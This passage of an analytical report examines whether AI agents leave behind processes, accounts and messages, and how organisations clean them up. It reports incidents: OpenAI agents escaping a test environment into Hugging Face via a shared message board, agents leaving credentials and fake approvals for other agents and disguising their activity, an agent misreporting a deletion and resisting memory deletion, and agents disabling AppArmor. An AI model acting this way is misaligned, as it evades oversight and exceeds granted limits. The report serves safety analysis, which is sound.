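- If the marker is missing or the journal is unreadable, it leaves the run alone. An operator should look into the unreadable ones.

With a sweep every five minutes, an abandoned agent could work for up to about 35 minutes after its user left, or longer if the reaper has a backlog.

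Closing a run is not a safe way to check whether it has finished, because the closing routine always records a final status and ends the run's log. A healthy run would be recorded as aborted or failed, and anyone who reconnected would find the log closed. The run would also drop off the reaper's list, so no later sweep would destroy its sandbox, and the company would keep paying for the machine after losing the work.

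A limit that is too short also does damage. Suppose an agent needs 45 minutes and its user disconnects after five. A limit of 30 minutes after disconnection stops the agent ten minutes before it would have finished, and any work it hasn't exported may be lost with the sandbox. Changes it has made outside the sandbox stay half done. For example, it might have switched off the old sales report without starting the new one. The limit would be unworkable for the agents that OpenAI's new infrastructure keeps running for days, unless it applied only to runs that had also stopped making progress.

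Running without a reaper also loses work. If the agent finishes after the user has left, TanStack's software doesn't save the transcript until somebody reconnects or the reaper runs. The developer has to schedule the reaper, so teardown isn't on by default. A developer who forgets gets no warning, the 30-minute limit has no effect, and abandoned sandboxes cost money indefinitely.

Even a scheduled reaper can save a run's transcript and then fail to destroy its sandbox. It won't try again, because the run is already off its list. The only notice is an error message, which is a good argument for the separate check at the end of the life cycle.

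### What three systems keep

Much of an agent can survive a short session limit. *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's documentation for its agent platform, gives an idle limit of roughly 70 to 140 seconds, compared with TanStack's 30 minutes. Reaching that limit only clears the agent from working memory. Its stored data and schedules remain, and the next event wakes it.

OpenAI's internal research environment came closer to the disposable design before July 2026. According to OpenAI, each run had an isolated container. Many runs shared a package service, which stored software for the agents to install.

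| System | What ends the environment | What goes | What survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TanStack | The reaper, if a developer has scheduled it | The sandbox and its files | The saved transcript and the record of the run |
| Cloudflare | About two minutes without activity, or a restart | Variables in memory, running timers and open requests | Databases, scheduled tasks and saved checkpoints |
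| OpenAI's research environment | Each run had its own container | The container's contents | Anything written to the shared package service |

TanStack also lets developers keep one sandbox alive for many runs. Journals from earlier runs build up inside it, and developers need a second cleanup function to remove them.

### Outside the container

The main limit of teardown is that it removes only what is inside the environment. An email the agent sent before teardown stays in the recipient's inbox. Accounts, webhooks and published files also survive, because other systems hold them.

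A company can move this boundary somewhat by giving each run its own storage in a shared service, as Casheekar and Tangirala did. That works for services the company controls, but nobody can create a separate copy of a customer's inbox for each run.

This problem has occurred in test environments. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a report from the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and other artifacts that agents in later test runs found and used. OpenAI's July incident, in which its agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, involved the same thing on a much larger scale.

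### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation. But on 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the shared package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a message board. The notes lasted until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage and incidentally cleared them. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

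| What persisted | Where | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original message board | OpenAI's package service | About eight weeks, from 12 May to early July |
| The rebuilt message board | The same service | 12 days, from 8 July until responders disabled it on 20 July |
| Files and credentials | A user's account at an outside company | In use from 9 to 13 July, with files still there about a week later |
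| Credentials and code from earlier activity | The package service's cache | Up to six days, until agents in a separate run used them on 19 July |

The cached material is the most informative case because agents from a different model and a different run used it. OpenAI explains that these agents could generate new administrator credentials from it, so they did not need to keep a program running.

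Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same pattern from the company's side, with many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and the means of controlling them kept on public services. Tech Wire Asia (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's later *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), says that each environment started without the previous session's state, and that the agent repeatedly rebuilt its tools, restored its communication channels and resumed. The activity lasted from 9 to 13 July. Losing an environment did little more than make the agent repeat some set-up, because it could fetch its tools again from outside.

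During the cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. Destroying the agents' own containers would not have removed any of these.

Published files lasted longest. The security company HiddenLayer found 544 objects in two public repositories that the agent had used, and retrieved 510 of them. On 25 September, more than ten weeks after the activity at Hugging Face ended, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed parts of the incident from public traces and offered the evidence as a download. Deleting the original files does not remove copies that other people have already made.

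The incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents do this, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the original message board relied on access that OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages, not on a break-in, and a much less capable agent could leave a note in a shared folder.

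### The costs of starting clean

OpenAI ran a shared package service because a clean container lacks most of the software a task needs, and a local store let agents install it more reliably and with less direct contact with the internet. The service helped make disposable environments usable, but it also carried notes between them. After the incident, OpenAI removed it from the research environment. A less drastic answer is to build common packages into the image and let only a separate, trusted process add anything to the cache, so that agents can read from it but can't leave messages there.

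Lost context is harder to replace. Cloudflare's documentation gives the example of an agent that manages a software project and starts a 20-minute test. When the result arrives, the agent's prompt and reasoning are no longer in memory. The agent could reload the whole conversation and pay for the model to process it again, or read a short summary it saved beforehand. Cloudflare considers a structured plan the most robust option for long-running agents. A plan also works well as an export, because a person can read "step 3 of 7" and see what the next session should do.

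Teardown can also destroy evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline. Automatic deletion could have removed both. Operators should continuously copy logs out of the environment and suspend deletion at any sign of trouble. Investigators can disconnect the machine, cancel its credentials and keep the disk, which can't do anything unless someone runs it.

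For a bounded task like the sales report, these drawbacks are small, and teardown seems clearly the right default. The case for it is weaker for agents with standing assignments, which companies want to sell. Cloudflare markets its platform for agents that last weeks or months, partly on price. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment, whereas conventional servers would keep all 10,000 running. Disposable environments save the same money, since a destroyed container costs nothing between tasks, but they lack the long-lived agent's memory.

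A company can keep an agent's memory without keeping the machine it ran on. If the owner divides the inbox assignment into daily tasks, each day's agent can start in a fresh container, load the record of answered messages and export an updated copy before teardown, which would delete everything else the agent created in the container that day.

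## Whether agents clean up after themselves

Many agents work on machines that outlast the task, such as the analyst's server, where nothing deletes their artifacts automatically. On these machines, the completion test works best if agents remove what they made, and the awareness test if they report it. The evidence, mostly from tests in 2026, suggests that principals can't rely on agents to do either, but it is too limited to show how often they fail.

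### Endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos*

The most detailed observations come from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with permanent storage. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, sometimes with administrator rights, which is more freedom than OpenClaw gives agents by default.

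In one case, the researchers tried four ways of getting agents into a loop that would waste resources. All the requests came from someone who didn't own the agents.

1. **Checking for changes.** The researcher asked an agent named Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes while checking less and less often, and stopped.
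2. **Watching a file.** Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and also watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so each check would change the thing it was checking. Ash wrote two scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition.
3. **Comparing notes.** Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to discuss their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. After about six minutes it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.
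4. **Relaying messages.** The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Starting from a question about how agents coordinate, they went on to design a coordination protocol. Flux also created a scheduled job that would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

After Ash set up the two scripts, the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash listed the problems, including that the processes would be "hard to manage/kill later". It then left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

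Shapira and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how long the relay lasted. In the February version, the agents exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the owner intervened. In the later web version, the relay lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The later figure is probably more accurate, because the research group has been checking the paper against its logs. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions* collects proposed corrections, each with evidence from the Discord or OpenClaw records.

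The difference in dates matters because it changes who cleaned up. If the relay ran for nine days, a person had to clean up after the agents, but if it ran for an hour, the agents removed their own relay jobs without anyone telling them to, as the completion test requires. Neither version of the case mentions anyone stopping Ash's scripts or Flux's polling job.

The cost was small in both cases. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single attempt at a server repair that used roughly 60 million input tokens, a thousand times as many as the nine-day relay. Ash's two scripts probably used no tokens once they were running, since an ordinary script doesn't call a model. Such scripts are easy to overlook because they don't lead to an unexpected bill.

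The request to check for changes included a stopping condition, and Ash followed it. The file-watching and relay requests had none, and the agents didn't add one. The instruction to answer email was similar. Four conversations are too few to establish a pattern, but a principal could easily say when to stop whenever a request involves watching or waiting.

The study also found that the agents rarely scheduled work unless their owner told them to. This was true even of Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously. That finding is consistent with these scripts if the agents seldom looked for reasons to keep going but chose a method with no end when a request implied continuing activity. The loop experiments provide no evidence about the study's two Claude agents, because Ash and Flux both ran on Kimi K2.5, which several newer models have since overtaken.

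### Failed deletions and missing reports

Ash also had trouble removing something when asked. A researcher emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. The researcher twice approved a plan to reset the entire email set-up on Ash's own machine, and Ash did so and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and had to reinstall the software.

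Ash destroyed something its owner needed and left the one thing it was supposed to delete. A rule that punished agents only for leaving things behind would make them more likely to destroy things people need. In the sales case, an agent that cleaned up too much might delete a service account that other people's programs had used for years.

Another researcher complained that Ash had named people in a public post without their consent. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone". But the current session still contained the whole conversation, so Ash could repeat the names. Ash later explained correctly how stored memory differs from the current session, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse.

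A researcher who didn't own the study's Claude agents, Doug and Mira, asked each of them to remember all their conversations. Each agent created a file and added to it after every exchange without telling the owner. Such a file can't act by itself, but it takes up the owner's storage for someone else's benefit, and the owner can't object without knowing that it exists.

### What InfraBench counted as cleanup

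InfraBench comes closer to measuring whether agents clean up after themselves. Gao and colleagues gave agents 12 system administration jobs, such as recovering a damaged database or repairing a storage system. They tested 18 combinations of agent software and model, with three attempts at each job. Each attempt started in a freshly built environment, where the agent had administrator rights and usually 30 minutes to work without human intervention. Scripts that the agents weren't supposed to see then checked the result.

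The checks fell into three groups. In the sales case, a functional check would test whether the report is correct, a durability check whether it still works after the server restarts, and a cleanup check whether anything remains from the fault or the repair.

| Type of check | Passed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

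All the cleanup checks come from two of the 12 jobs, and much of the mess was probably there before the agents started. The last row therefore doesn't establish that agents leave a mess behind about 60% of the time.

One job recreated a real incident at a university computing centre involving Pelican, software for sharing scientific data. Someone had rebuilt a server, and its new identity no longer matched the central registry, so users couldn't get their data. The agent had to repair the mismatch, restore dependent services, and close the incident by clearing a marker. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left the marker in place. Only one of 54 attempts, which used the model Grok 4.5, cleared it.

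In the other task, the agent had to correct Slurm settings that had drifted from their intended values. Slurm distributes work among the machines in a computing cluster.

| What remained | Cleanup checks passed | Who probably put it there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pelican: a marker for an open incident | 1 of 54 | The researchers, when they recreated the incident |
| Slurm: incorrect scheduler limits | 188 of 432, including the packaging residue | The researchers, as part of the fault |
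| Slurm: residue from software packaging | Included above | Unclear |

The packaging residue is therefore the only item that the agents may have created themselves. Gao and colleagues don't say who created it or report its pass rate separately from that of the scheduler limits, so none of the 486 checks is clearly a test of whether an agent removed its own artifacts. The Pelican result, the most striking, almost certainly doesn't test this.

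Gao and colleagues found that agents tended to stop at a visible sign of success without checking what else remained to be done. Better models didn't solve this. All 18 combinations of agent and model missed cleanup in at least one attempt, including Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5, which had the highest overall score.

An agent that stops as soon as the service works might well forget a temporary process it started. But it might do better with artifacts it made itself, because its own commands are in its record of the session, whereas it had to discover the Pelican marker and may not have known that clearing it was part of the job. InfraBench can't show which is more likely.

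The benchmark contains one clear example of agents making a lasting change beyond what the job required. In a deployment across seven machines, two combinations disabled AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do, because its rules for one program were interfering. Other attempts addressed only that program's rules. Unless someone turns AppArmor back on, all seven machines remain less protected after the agent finishes.

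Agents can also leave too little in place. They failed about a fifth of the durability checks. For example, an agent that fixes the running system without saving the change leaves a repair that a restart could undo. In the sales case, the analyst would get a correct report only until the next reboot. Pressure on agents to remove more could make this problem worse.

### Accounts left for other agents

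The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident involving artifacts that agents had clearly made themselves (*Incident Report*, 2026). In July, its researchers tested seven models on simulated computer networks. They ran 122 attempts, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

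One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other artifacts, and later agents found and used them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent running Mythos 5 deliberately published its own GitHub login details where others would find them. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report in which an agent trying to get malicious code into a public project left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, stating that the project had approved the code.

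None of these artifacts needed a running process. Another agent could continue the work with just a login and a page of instructions. This also happened in the Hugging Face incident, where agents came across the message board and joined the attack, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI ended every run within an hour of the security alert, but then had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

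In the same incident, after a member of the public warned that the proposed code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. No principal would want this kind of cleanup, but an instruction to "leave no trace" could encourage it. The completion test should therefore require agents to remove anything that can still act but keep the record of what they did.

### Forgetting, over-helpfulness and instrumental behaviour

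Suppose that on Monday the administrator finds the process watching the sales database. The agent may have started it for a test and forgotten it. It may have left the process running to help the analyst by catching late entries, which would be over-helpfulness. Or the process may have been instrumental, serving some further goal of the agent's, such as keeping access to the database for later work.

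An agent's motive affects the remedy, whether or not it should matter to a ban. A reminder to check for leftovers could fix forgetting, and clearer limits on the task could fix over-helpfulness. Neither is a safe remedy for instrumental behaviour, because the agent would have a reason to get around them. The company would instead need controls that the agent can't change.

The process looks the same in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them by inspecting the server, which limits what InfraBench can show about motives. Its results are consistent with forgetting, but an agent that had never noticed the Pelican marker would also have left it there. Gao and colleagues also examined the agents' actions, which show where an agent stopped but often not why.

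Ash probably did not forget about the two background scripts it left running, because it had just explained why such scripts are hard to stop. Its offer to build a larger version looks more like misdirected over-helpfulness, since the request came from someone other than its owner.

In another conversation, the researcher who had complained about the public post demanded that Ash delete its whole memory file. Ash refused, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". A few days later, someone who had copied the owner's display name opened a new private channel and told Ash to delete all its memory and instruction files, and Ash did. This suggests that the earlier refusal depended more on who was asking than on a settled aim of preserving itself, although two conversations with one agent can't rule out such an aim.

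AISI's incident is the best evidence of instrumental behaviour, because the agent addressed its instructions to other agents working on the same challenge. It clearly hadn't forgotten the accounts. But AISI concluded that the agents were ultimately trying to complete their assigned task. Leaving an account for others was a means to that end, and doesn't show that the agent wanted to stay active for its own sake.

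The circumstances also made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct information. AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents not to use the internet in this way. Schneier read the prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

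It is also unclear what the agents understood. iTnews quotes one agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but that agent apparently went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. If an agent believes real people are part of a test, it may leave accounts behind for them to deal with but not intend any lasting effect on the world.

Evidence that agents can persist does not show whether they are motivated to. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an agent that spreads copies of itself through a network, but they had designed it to do so.

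### What rate the evidence supports

None of these sources supports an estimate of how often agents leave unwanted artifacts behind in ordinary use.

In *Agents of Chaos*, two of the four attempts to cause a loop produced processes with no end. But Shapira and colleagues designed the requests to cause trouble, and each attempt was meant to be harder to resist than the last. They say they aimed to establish that such failures occur, not to estimate how often. InfraBench does measure a rate, but its 61% failure rate for cleanup covers only particular checks in two repairs.

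The figures from AISI look more promising. Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs (8%). These were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). However, these figures cover every kind of unsanctioned action, including malicious emails, and AISI doesn't state how many runs left something that another agent could use. The tests also ran without safeguards that ordinary users' agents have.

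Calculating a rate also normally means treating each run as a separate trial, but some of AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that when a run can use a credential from an earlier run, its results depend on that run. For example, if one agent's published login had led three others to misbehave, four of the ten runs would reflect a single event. Casheekar and Tangirala also caution that the AISI and OpenAI incidents don't show how often such incidents happen elsewhere.

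A better measurement would be fairly simple. Researchers could give agents ordinary tasks on a typical company system and have software list the scheduled jobs, processes, accounts, keys and webhooks before each task and after the agent stops. Comparing the lists would show what the agent had added, and this comparison is needed to explain the packaging residue in InfraBench. Someone familiar with the task would then exclude whatever the request called for, so the nightly job wouldn't count against the agent if the analyst wanted a report every night.

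This would produce two useful figures. The first is the share of runs that leave at least one unrequested artifact that can still act, which matters most to the completion test. The second is the share of those artifacts that the agent mentions in its final report, which matters most to the awareness test. If an agent often leaves such artifacts but reports most of them, a company could accept this and have other software clean up the ones it lists.

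The study would have to be large, because even a low rate matters when an agent runs many tasks. If 100 independent runs left nothing behind, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that completed ten tasks a day would leave something behind about twice a week.

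## Whether organisations find and remove what is left behind

An agent that often leaves things behind does little harm if someone at the company soon finds and removes them. The awareness and revocability tests both depend on someone doing this. Companies haven't run AI agents long enough to have much of a record, but they have dealt with similar problems for many years when employees leave and when cloud resources no longer have an owner.

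### When an employee leaves

Deprovisioning means removing the accounts, credentials and access of a person or program that no longer needs them. The main US government rules are in the same NIST catalogue as the control on non-persistence. A control called AC-2 covers accounts in general, and PS-4 covers people whose employment ends. Together, NIST's controls amount to roughly this procedure:

1. Someone tells the account managers that the employee is leaving.
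2. They disable the employee's access to the organisation's systems.
3. They revoke the employee's credentials and change the password of any account that the employee shared with colleagues.
4. Someone interviews the employee about continuing duties, such as confidentiality, and collects laptops, keys and passes.
5. The organisation makes sure that it can still get into the files and systems the employee controlled.
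6. Reviewers go through all accounts at regular intervals, which should catch any that the earlier steps missed.

NIST lets each organisation set its own deadlines, so one that allows a month can comply as fully as one that allows an hour. Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination* lists the duty itself for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and matches it to clauses in dozens of other frameworks, including the US security rule for health data.

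Suppose the analyst in the sales case leaves the company in December. The procedure closes the analyst's own login, but the service account is under a different name, so it stays open unless someone recorded that it was created for the analyst's task. An addition to AC-2, which Open Security Architecture lists for moderate- and high-impact systems, is meant for such cases and requires organisations to disable accounts that have expired, have been inactive for a set time or no longer have a user. But the nightly job logs in each time it runs, so the account never looks inactive. The only remaining sign is that its owner has left, which nobody can notice if no owner was ever recorded.

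Organisations also miss much easier steps. Robert Steele resigned from a federal contractor, joined a competitor, and spent nine months secretly logging in to his old employer's email server, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Robert Steele* (Diaz, 2014). The law firm Parker Poe (2015) notes that the employer had neglected to change the passwords he used. One case can't show how common this is, but here the employer could have revoked access and didn't.

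### Code that departing staff left behind

Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contractor who looked after servers at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company. At about 1 p.m. on 24 October 2008, he learned that he had lost the job for using a script to change server settings without his supervisor's permission. Inman (2009), a property news site, describes the rest of the day based on the FBI's complaint. At 2:53 p.m., someone using Makwana's login and laptop entered a development server. He handed in the laptop at 4:30, but Fannie Mae's procurement department did not block his access until that evening.

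Five days later, an engineer found a malicious script inside a routine program that ran every morning at nine. According to the United States Attorney's Office's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), Makwana intended the script to run on 31 January 2009, spread through a network of almost 5,000 servers and destroy all their data. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

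Closing Makwana's account at 1 p.m. would probably have prevented this, but by the time it was closed in the evening, the script was already in a job that the servers ran regardless. A list of scheduled jobs would not have revealed the change, because he altered an existing job instead of adding a new one. A useful scan has to compare what each job runs as well as its name.

In Davis Lu's case, deprovisioning itself triggered the damage. Lu, a software developer for a company in Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, one of his programs would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in its directory. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". On 9 September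 2019, the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and the program locked out thousands of users around the world. He received a four-year prison sentence in August 2025.

NIST suggests that organisations should sometimes disable an account before telling the employee. Doing so would have stopped Makwana, but it would only have set off Davis Lu's program sooner. Lu's employer had to find the code before disabling his account. It probably had about five weeks to do so, since Lu had put malicious code on the network by 4 August, and some of it was already crashing servers.

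Both men meant harm, so their cases are weak evidence about ordinary leftovers, which nobody hides. But deprovisioning can trigger problems in an artifact even when nobody meant harm, as it would with the webhook in the sales case.

### Cloud resources that strangers took over

Most abandoned resources just cost money. Some are dangerous because a stranger can take over the name that the owner gave up. With a website, this happens as follows:

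1. A company creates a site on a cloud platform and chooses the name "spring-sale" for it.
2. The company adds a record to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, so that an address under its own domain leads to spring-sale.
3. When the sale ends, the company deletes the site but forgets the record, which now "dangles" because it points to nothing.
4. A stranger opens an account on the same platform and creates a new site called "spring-sale". Anyone who visits the company's address now gets the stranger's pages.

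Companies should delete the DNS record as soon as they release the resource it points to, but *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) observes that they often forget, and the record then stays indefinitely. Deleting the record first would be safer still, because the address would never point to a name that someone else could claim.

Earlier researchers had counted dangling records, from 467 in 2016 to over 700,000 in a later, broader study, but hadn't shown that anyone exploited them. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) looked for real takeovers in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*. They began in January 2020 with 1.5 million addresses that led to cloud platforms and belonged to large companies, governments, universities and popular websites, and the list doubled over three years. Every week they downloaded pages and looked for suspicious changes, such as thousands of new pages about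 gambling on an engineering company's site.

Researchers found 20,904 takeovers, which affected 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. One organisation lost control of more than 100 addresses. Most of the people who took over addresses wanted to exploit the victims' good reputation with search engines, and about 75% of the pages the researchers collected contained tricks to raise search rankings.

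The takeovers amount to less than 1% of the monitored addresses, but this doesn't show what share of abandoned resources companies clean up. Most of the addresses were probably still in proper use, and a dangling record that no stranger had exploited wouldn't have counted. The length of the takeovers is more informative. Many owners corrected the record within 15 days of the first abusive page the researchers saw, but more than a third of the takeovers lasted over 65 days, and some over a year. These organisations could have fixed the problem by changing one record. The evidence was also on their own public websites, where it is much easier to notice than a forgotten job on an internal server.

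Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, describe more recent victims. In February 2025, a group they call Hazy Hawk took over a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) address that had apparently served a test application. It also took over a French government address for the Olympic Games. Officials had taken the site down after the event but left its DNS record in place.

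Storage has the same weakness. Amazon's cloud customers keep files in "buckets", each with a unique name that becomes available again when the bucket is deleted. In late 2024, the security company watchTowr looked for abandoned buckets that software or web pages still referred to. Its *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur* reports that the company registered about 150 of them for a little over $400, including logging. In two months the buckets received more than eight million requests, some from NASA, military networks and banks. Many were for software updates, and an attacker could have answered them with malicious ones. A web page that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had published 12 years earlier still linked to a software patch in one of the buckets.

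The previous owners had cleaned up by deleting their unused buckets, but this made the names available to others. Leaving the buckets in their owners' accounts would have been fairly harmless. The completion test would have agents remove things many times a day, and an agent that deletes a bucket at its endpoint but leaves a link to it in a script could create a risk that wasn't there before. Removing an artifact safely means also removing whatever refers to it, or preventing others from reusing its name when the references are in other people's systems. Amazon did the latter for watchTowr's 150 buckets.

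### Remedies for forgotten resources

The remedy with the best evidence is for the platform to add random characters to each name, so that a stranger can't choose to register the same one. This doesn't require anyone to remember to clean up. Frieß and colleagues found that every takeover in their data involved a name that the customer had been free to choose. They found none on Google's cloud, which assigned random names. That may be because attackers preferred the easiest targets, since earlier research had shown that they could also capture randomly assigned addresses by trying repeatedly. Some platforms have added other protections. Portal and Burton mention that Microsoft's Azure can prevent takeovers even where a dangling record exists, but the CDC's address was on Azure, so the protection evidently didn't cover every case.

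Random names make it less dangerous to forget something, but they don't remove it. A company still has to find a nightly job that nobody needs and decide what to do with it.

An owner tag, which is a label on a resource such as "owner: sales analytics; task: nightly report; review: 1 March", helps with the decision. Companies can configure many cloud platforms to refuse new resources that lack one, and an agent's tool layer can add the tag automatically when the agent creates a resource. The company still has to know whom to name as the owner, and many don't. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented.

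Companies can also use systems in which deleting one object deletes everything that depends on it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, works this way. A scheduled job creates a new task object for each run, and that object creates the containers that do the work. Each object carries a reference to the one that created it. If someone deletes the scheduled job, Kubernetes uses these references to find and delete its tasks and containers too, unless the person chooses to keep them.

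An agent platform could treat the assigned task as the owner of everything the agent creates, so that closing the task removes the watching process and the service account together. To keep the report running, the analyst would have to transfer the nightly job and its account to another owner before the task closed. The ownership link also works only inside systems that recognise it, so the webhook would remain unless the reporting system supported the link.

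As in an inventory, the owner should be a role rather than an individual employee. Otherwise, when the analyst left, colleagues would lose reports they relied on. Rules on departing staff guard against this kind of loss. Besides NIST's requirement to retain access, the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Maintaining User Accounts* tells state agencies to preserve a leaver's files and coordinate access to them with the leaver's manager.

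Organisations can run scheduled sweeps to look for anything other measures missed. Missouri's agencies must periodically review accounts for any that are inactive, idle or orphaned. To look for dangling records, a company would list every address it has published, follow each one to the cloud resource behind it, and check that it still owns that resource. The company can do this better than an attacker because it can compare the results with its own list of resources instead of guessing from outside.

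The sweep needs a reliable way to check whether an address is in use, though. Frieß and colleagues tried three checks on the hijacked addresses, all of which had been in use. A ping, which tests whether a machine is reachable, got an answer from 72%, and a request for a web page got one from 89%. A connection to the usual web ports succeeded for 93%, but that figure is too high because a shared server can accept a connection for a site it no longer hosts. A sweep that relied on pings would report many working sites as dead, and an administrator who trusted it might delete records that people needed.

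Another NIST addition to AC-2 has the system remove or disable temporary accounts after a set period, without waiting for a review. This happens automatically, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The rule could easily cover an account that an agent creates for one task, but only if the agent or its tool layer marks the account as temporary when creating it.

### Surveys on retiring AI agents

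Few organisations appear to have extended these practices to AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and only 21% reported having a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security, a company that sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

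If the respondents were a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 17% and 25%. The sponsor's interest in a low number is a bigger concern than sampling error. The question was also about retiring whole agents. A company could have a formal process for that and still do nothing about a webhook an agent left behind after one task. A small company might also retire its agents reliably without a written process.

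The survey is best known for the Alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems, but the respondents had reported discovering previously unknown agents during the past year. That is partly good news, since an organisation has to look, or at least pay attention, to discover one. The more worrying result is that 68% said they were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half of them were confident and had also discovered unknown agents within the year.

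Such figures vary considerably between surveys. In the same survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, compared with 47% in another survey from the Cloud Security Alliance. The 21% figure is therefore better evidence that formal processes are uncommon than of their exact frequency.

### How agents differ from employees

In most of the cases involving employees and cloud resources, the organisation had the right and the technical means to remove what was left behind, but nobody acted in time. The same problem applies to AI agents, since nothing about them makes people more attentive. An agent's artifacts may get less attention because no colleague remembers creating them.

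However, agents finish tasks far more often than employees leave. Suppose a company loses 150 employees a year and runs 100 agents, each of which finishes ten tasks every working day. The agents would finish about 250,000 tasks a year. A 15-minute checklist for each task would take 62,500 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time staff. If 3% of the tasks left something behind, the company would accumulate 7,500 unwanted artifacts a year, or 30 every working day. A quarterly review that works for departing employees would have to cover nearly 2,000 new artifacts each time. The Cloud Security Alliance and the software company Strata Identity similarly concluded in a February 2026 survey that access systems designed around people can't keep up with agents.

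The procedure for employees is a good list of what to do, but people can't carry it out by hand for every task. Software can, and the end of an agent's task is easier to detect than an employee's departure. IT departments learn of a departure from managers and personnel staff, and NIST acknowledges that in large organisations the notice may arrive late or not at all. Agent software can detect the end of a task immediately and start the cleanup itself once any pending work has finished.

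Agents run by an outside company are more like Makwana, who was a contractor. NIST requires outside providers to tell the organisation when one of their workers with access leaves or moves to another job. A contract for an outside agent could require the provider to give similar notice when a task ends or when it replaces the agent, and to list the credentials the agent held.

An agent also has no exit interview, which matters less than it seems because the interview in NIST's PS-4 control is mainly about the employee's continuing obligations. PS-4 does not require anyone to ask which scripts and scheduled jobs the employee has left running. A sensible manager would ask anyway, but the employee may have forgotten, and may be unreachable six months later.

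Unlike an employee, an agent may leave a log of every command it ran. Logs helped even in Makwana's case, where they connected the development server to his login and laptop, though his script would have erased them if it had run. The log must also show whether the agent or a person acted. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell their agents' activity from that of people. If the agent in the sales case had worked under the analyst's own login, an administrator who searched the server's records in December would find a service account that the analyst had apparently created but didn't remember.

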